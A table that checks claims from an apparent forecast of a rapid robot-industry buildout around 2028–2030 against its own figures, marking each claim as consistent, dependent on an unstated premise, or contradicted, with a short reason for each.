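| Claim | Verdict | Reason or missing premise |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of American car plants could make 100,000 robots a month | Consistent | Floor space and the trend in reducer supply both roughly allow it |
| The zones are running by May 2028 | Possible only with an unstated premise | The first zones are built around existing factories |
| A million robots of all kinds a month by mid-2028 | Possible only with an unstated premise | Suppliers order their machines well before February 2028, and only about a tenth of the robots are humanoids |
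| The same, if all of them are humanoids | Contradicted | Five times the wartime growth of tanks gives less than a third of it, and the authors themselves count other machines |
| A million a month by the end of 2028 | Possible only with an unstated premise | Either few of the robots need precision gears, or gear makers expand two years sooner than Denain and Rivière think possible |
| The zones would double in about a year, and faster with trade | Consistent | Binder's improved methods allow it even if the zones reinvest only 60 percent |
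| The robot economy fills large parts of the ocean by early 2030 | Contradicted | It would have to double about every seven weeks, far faster than the authors' own figures |
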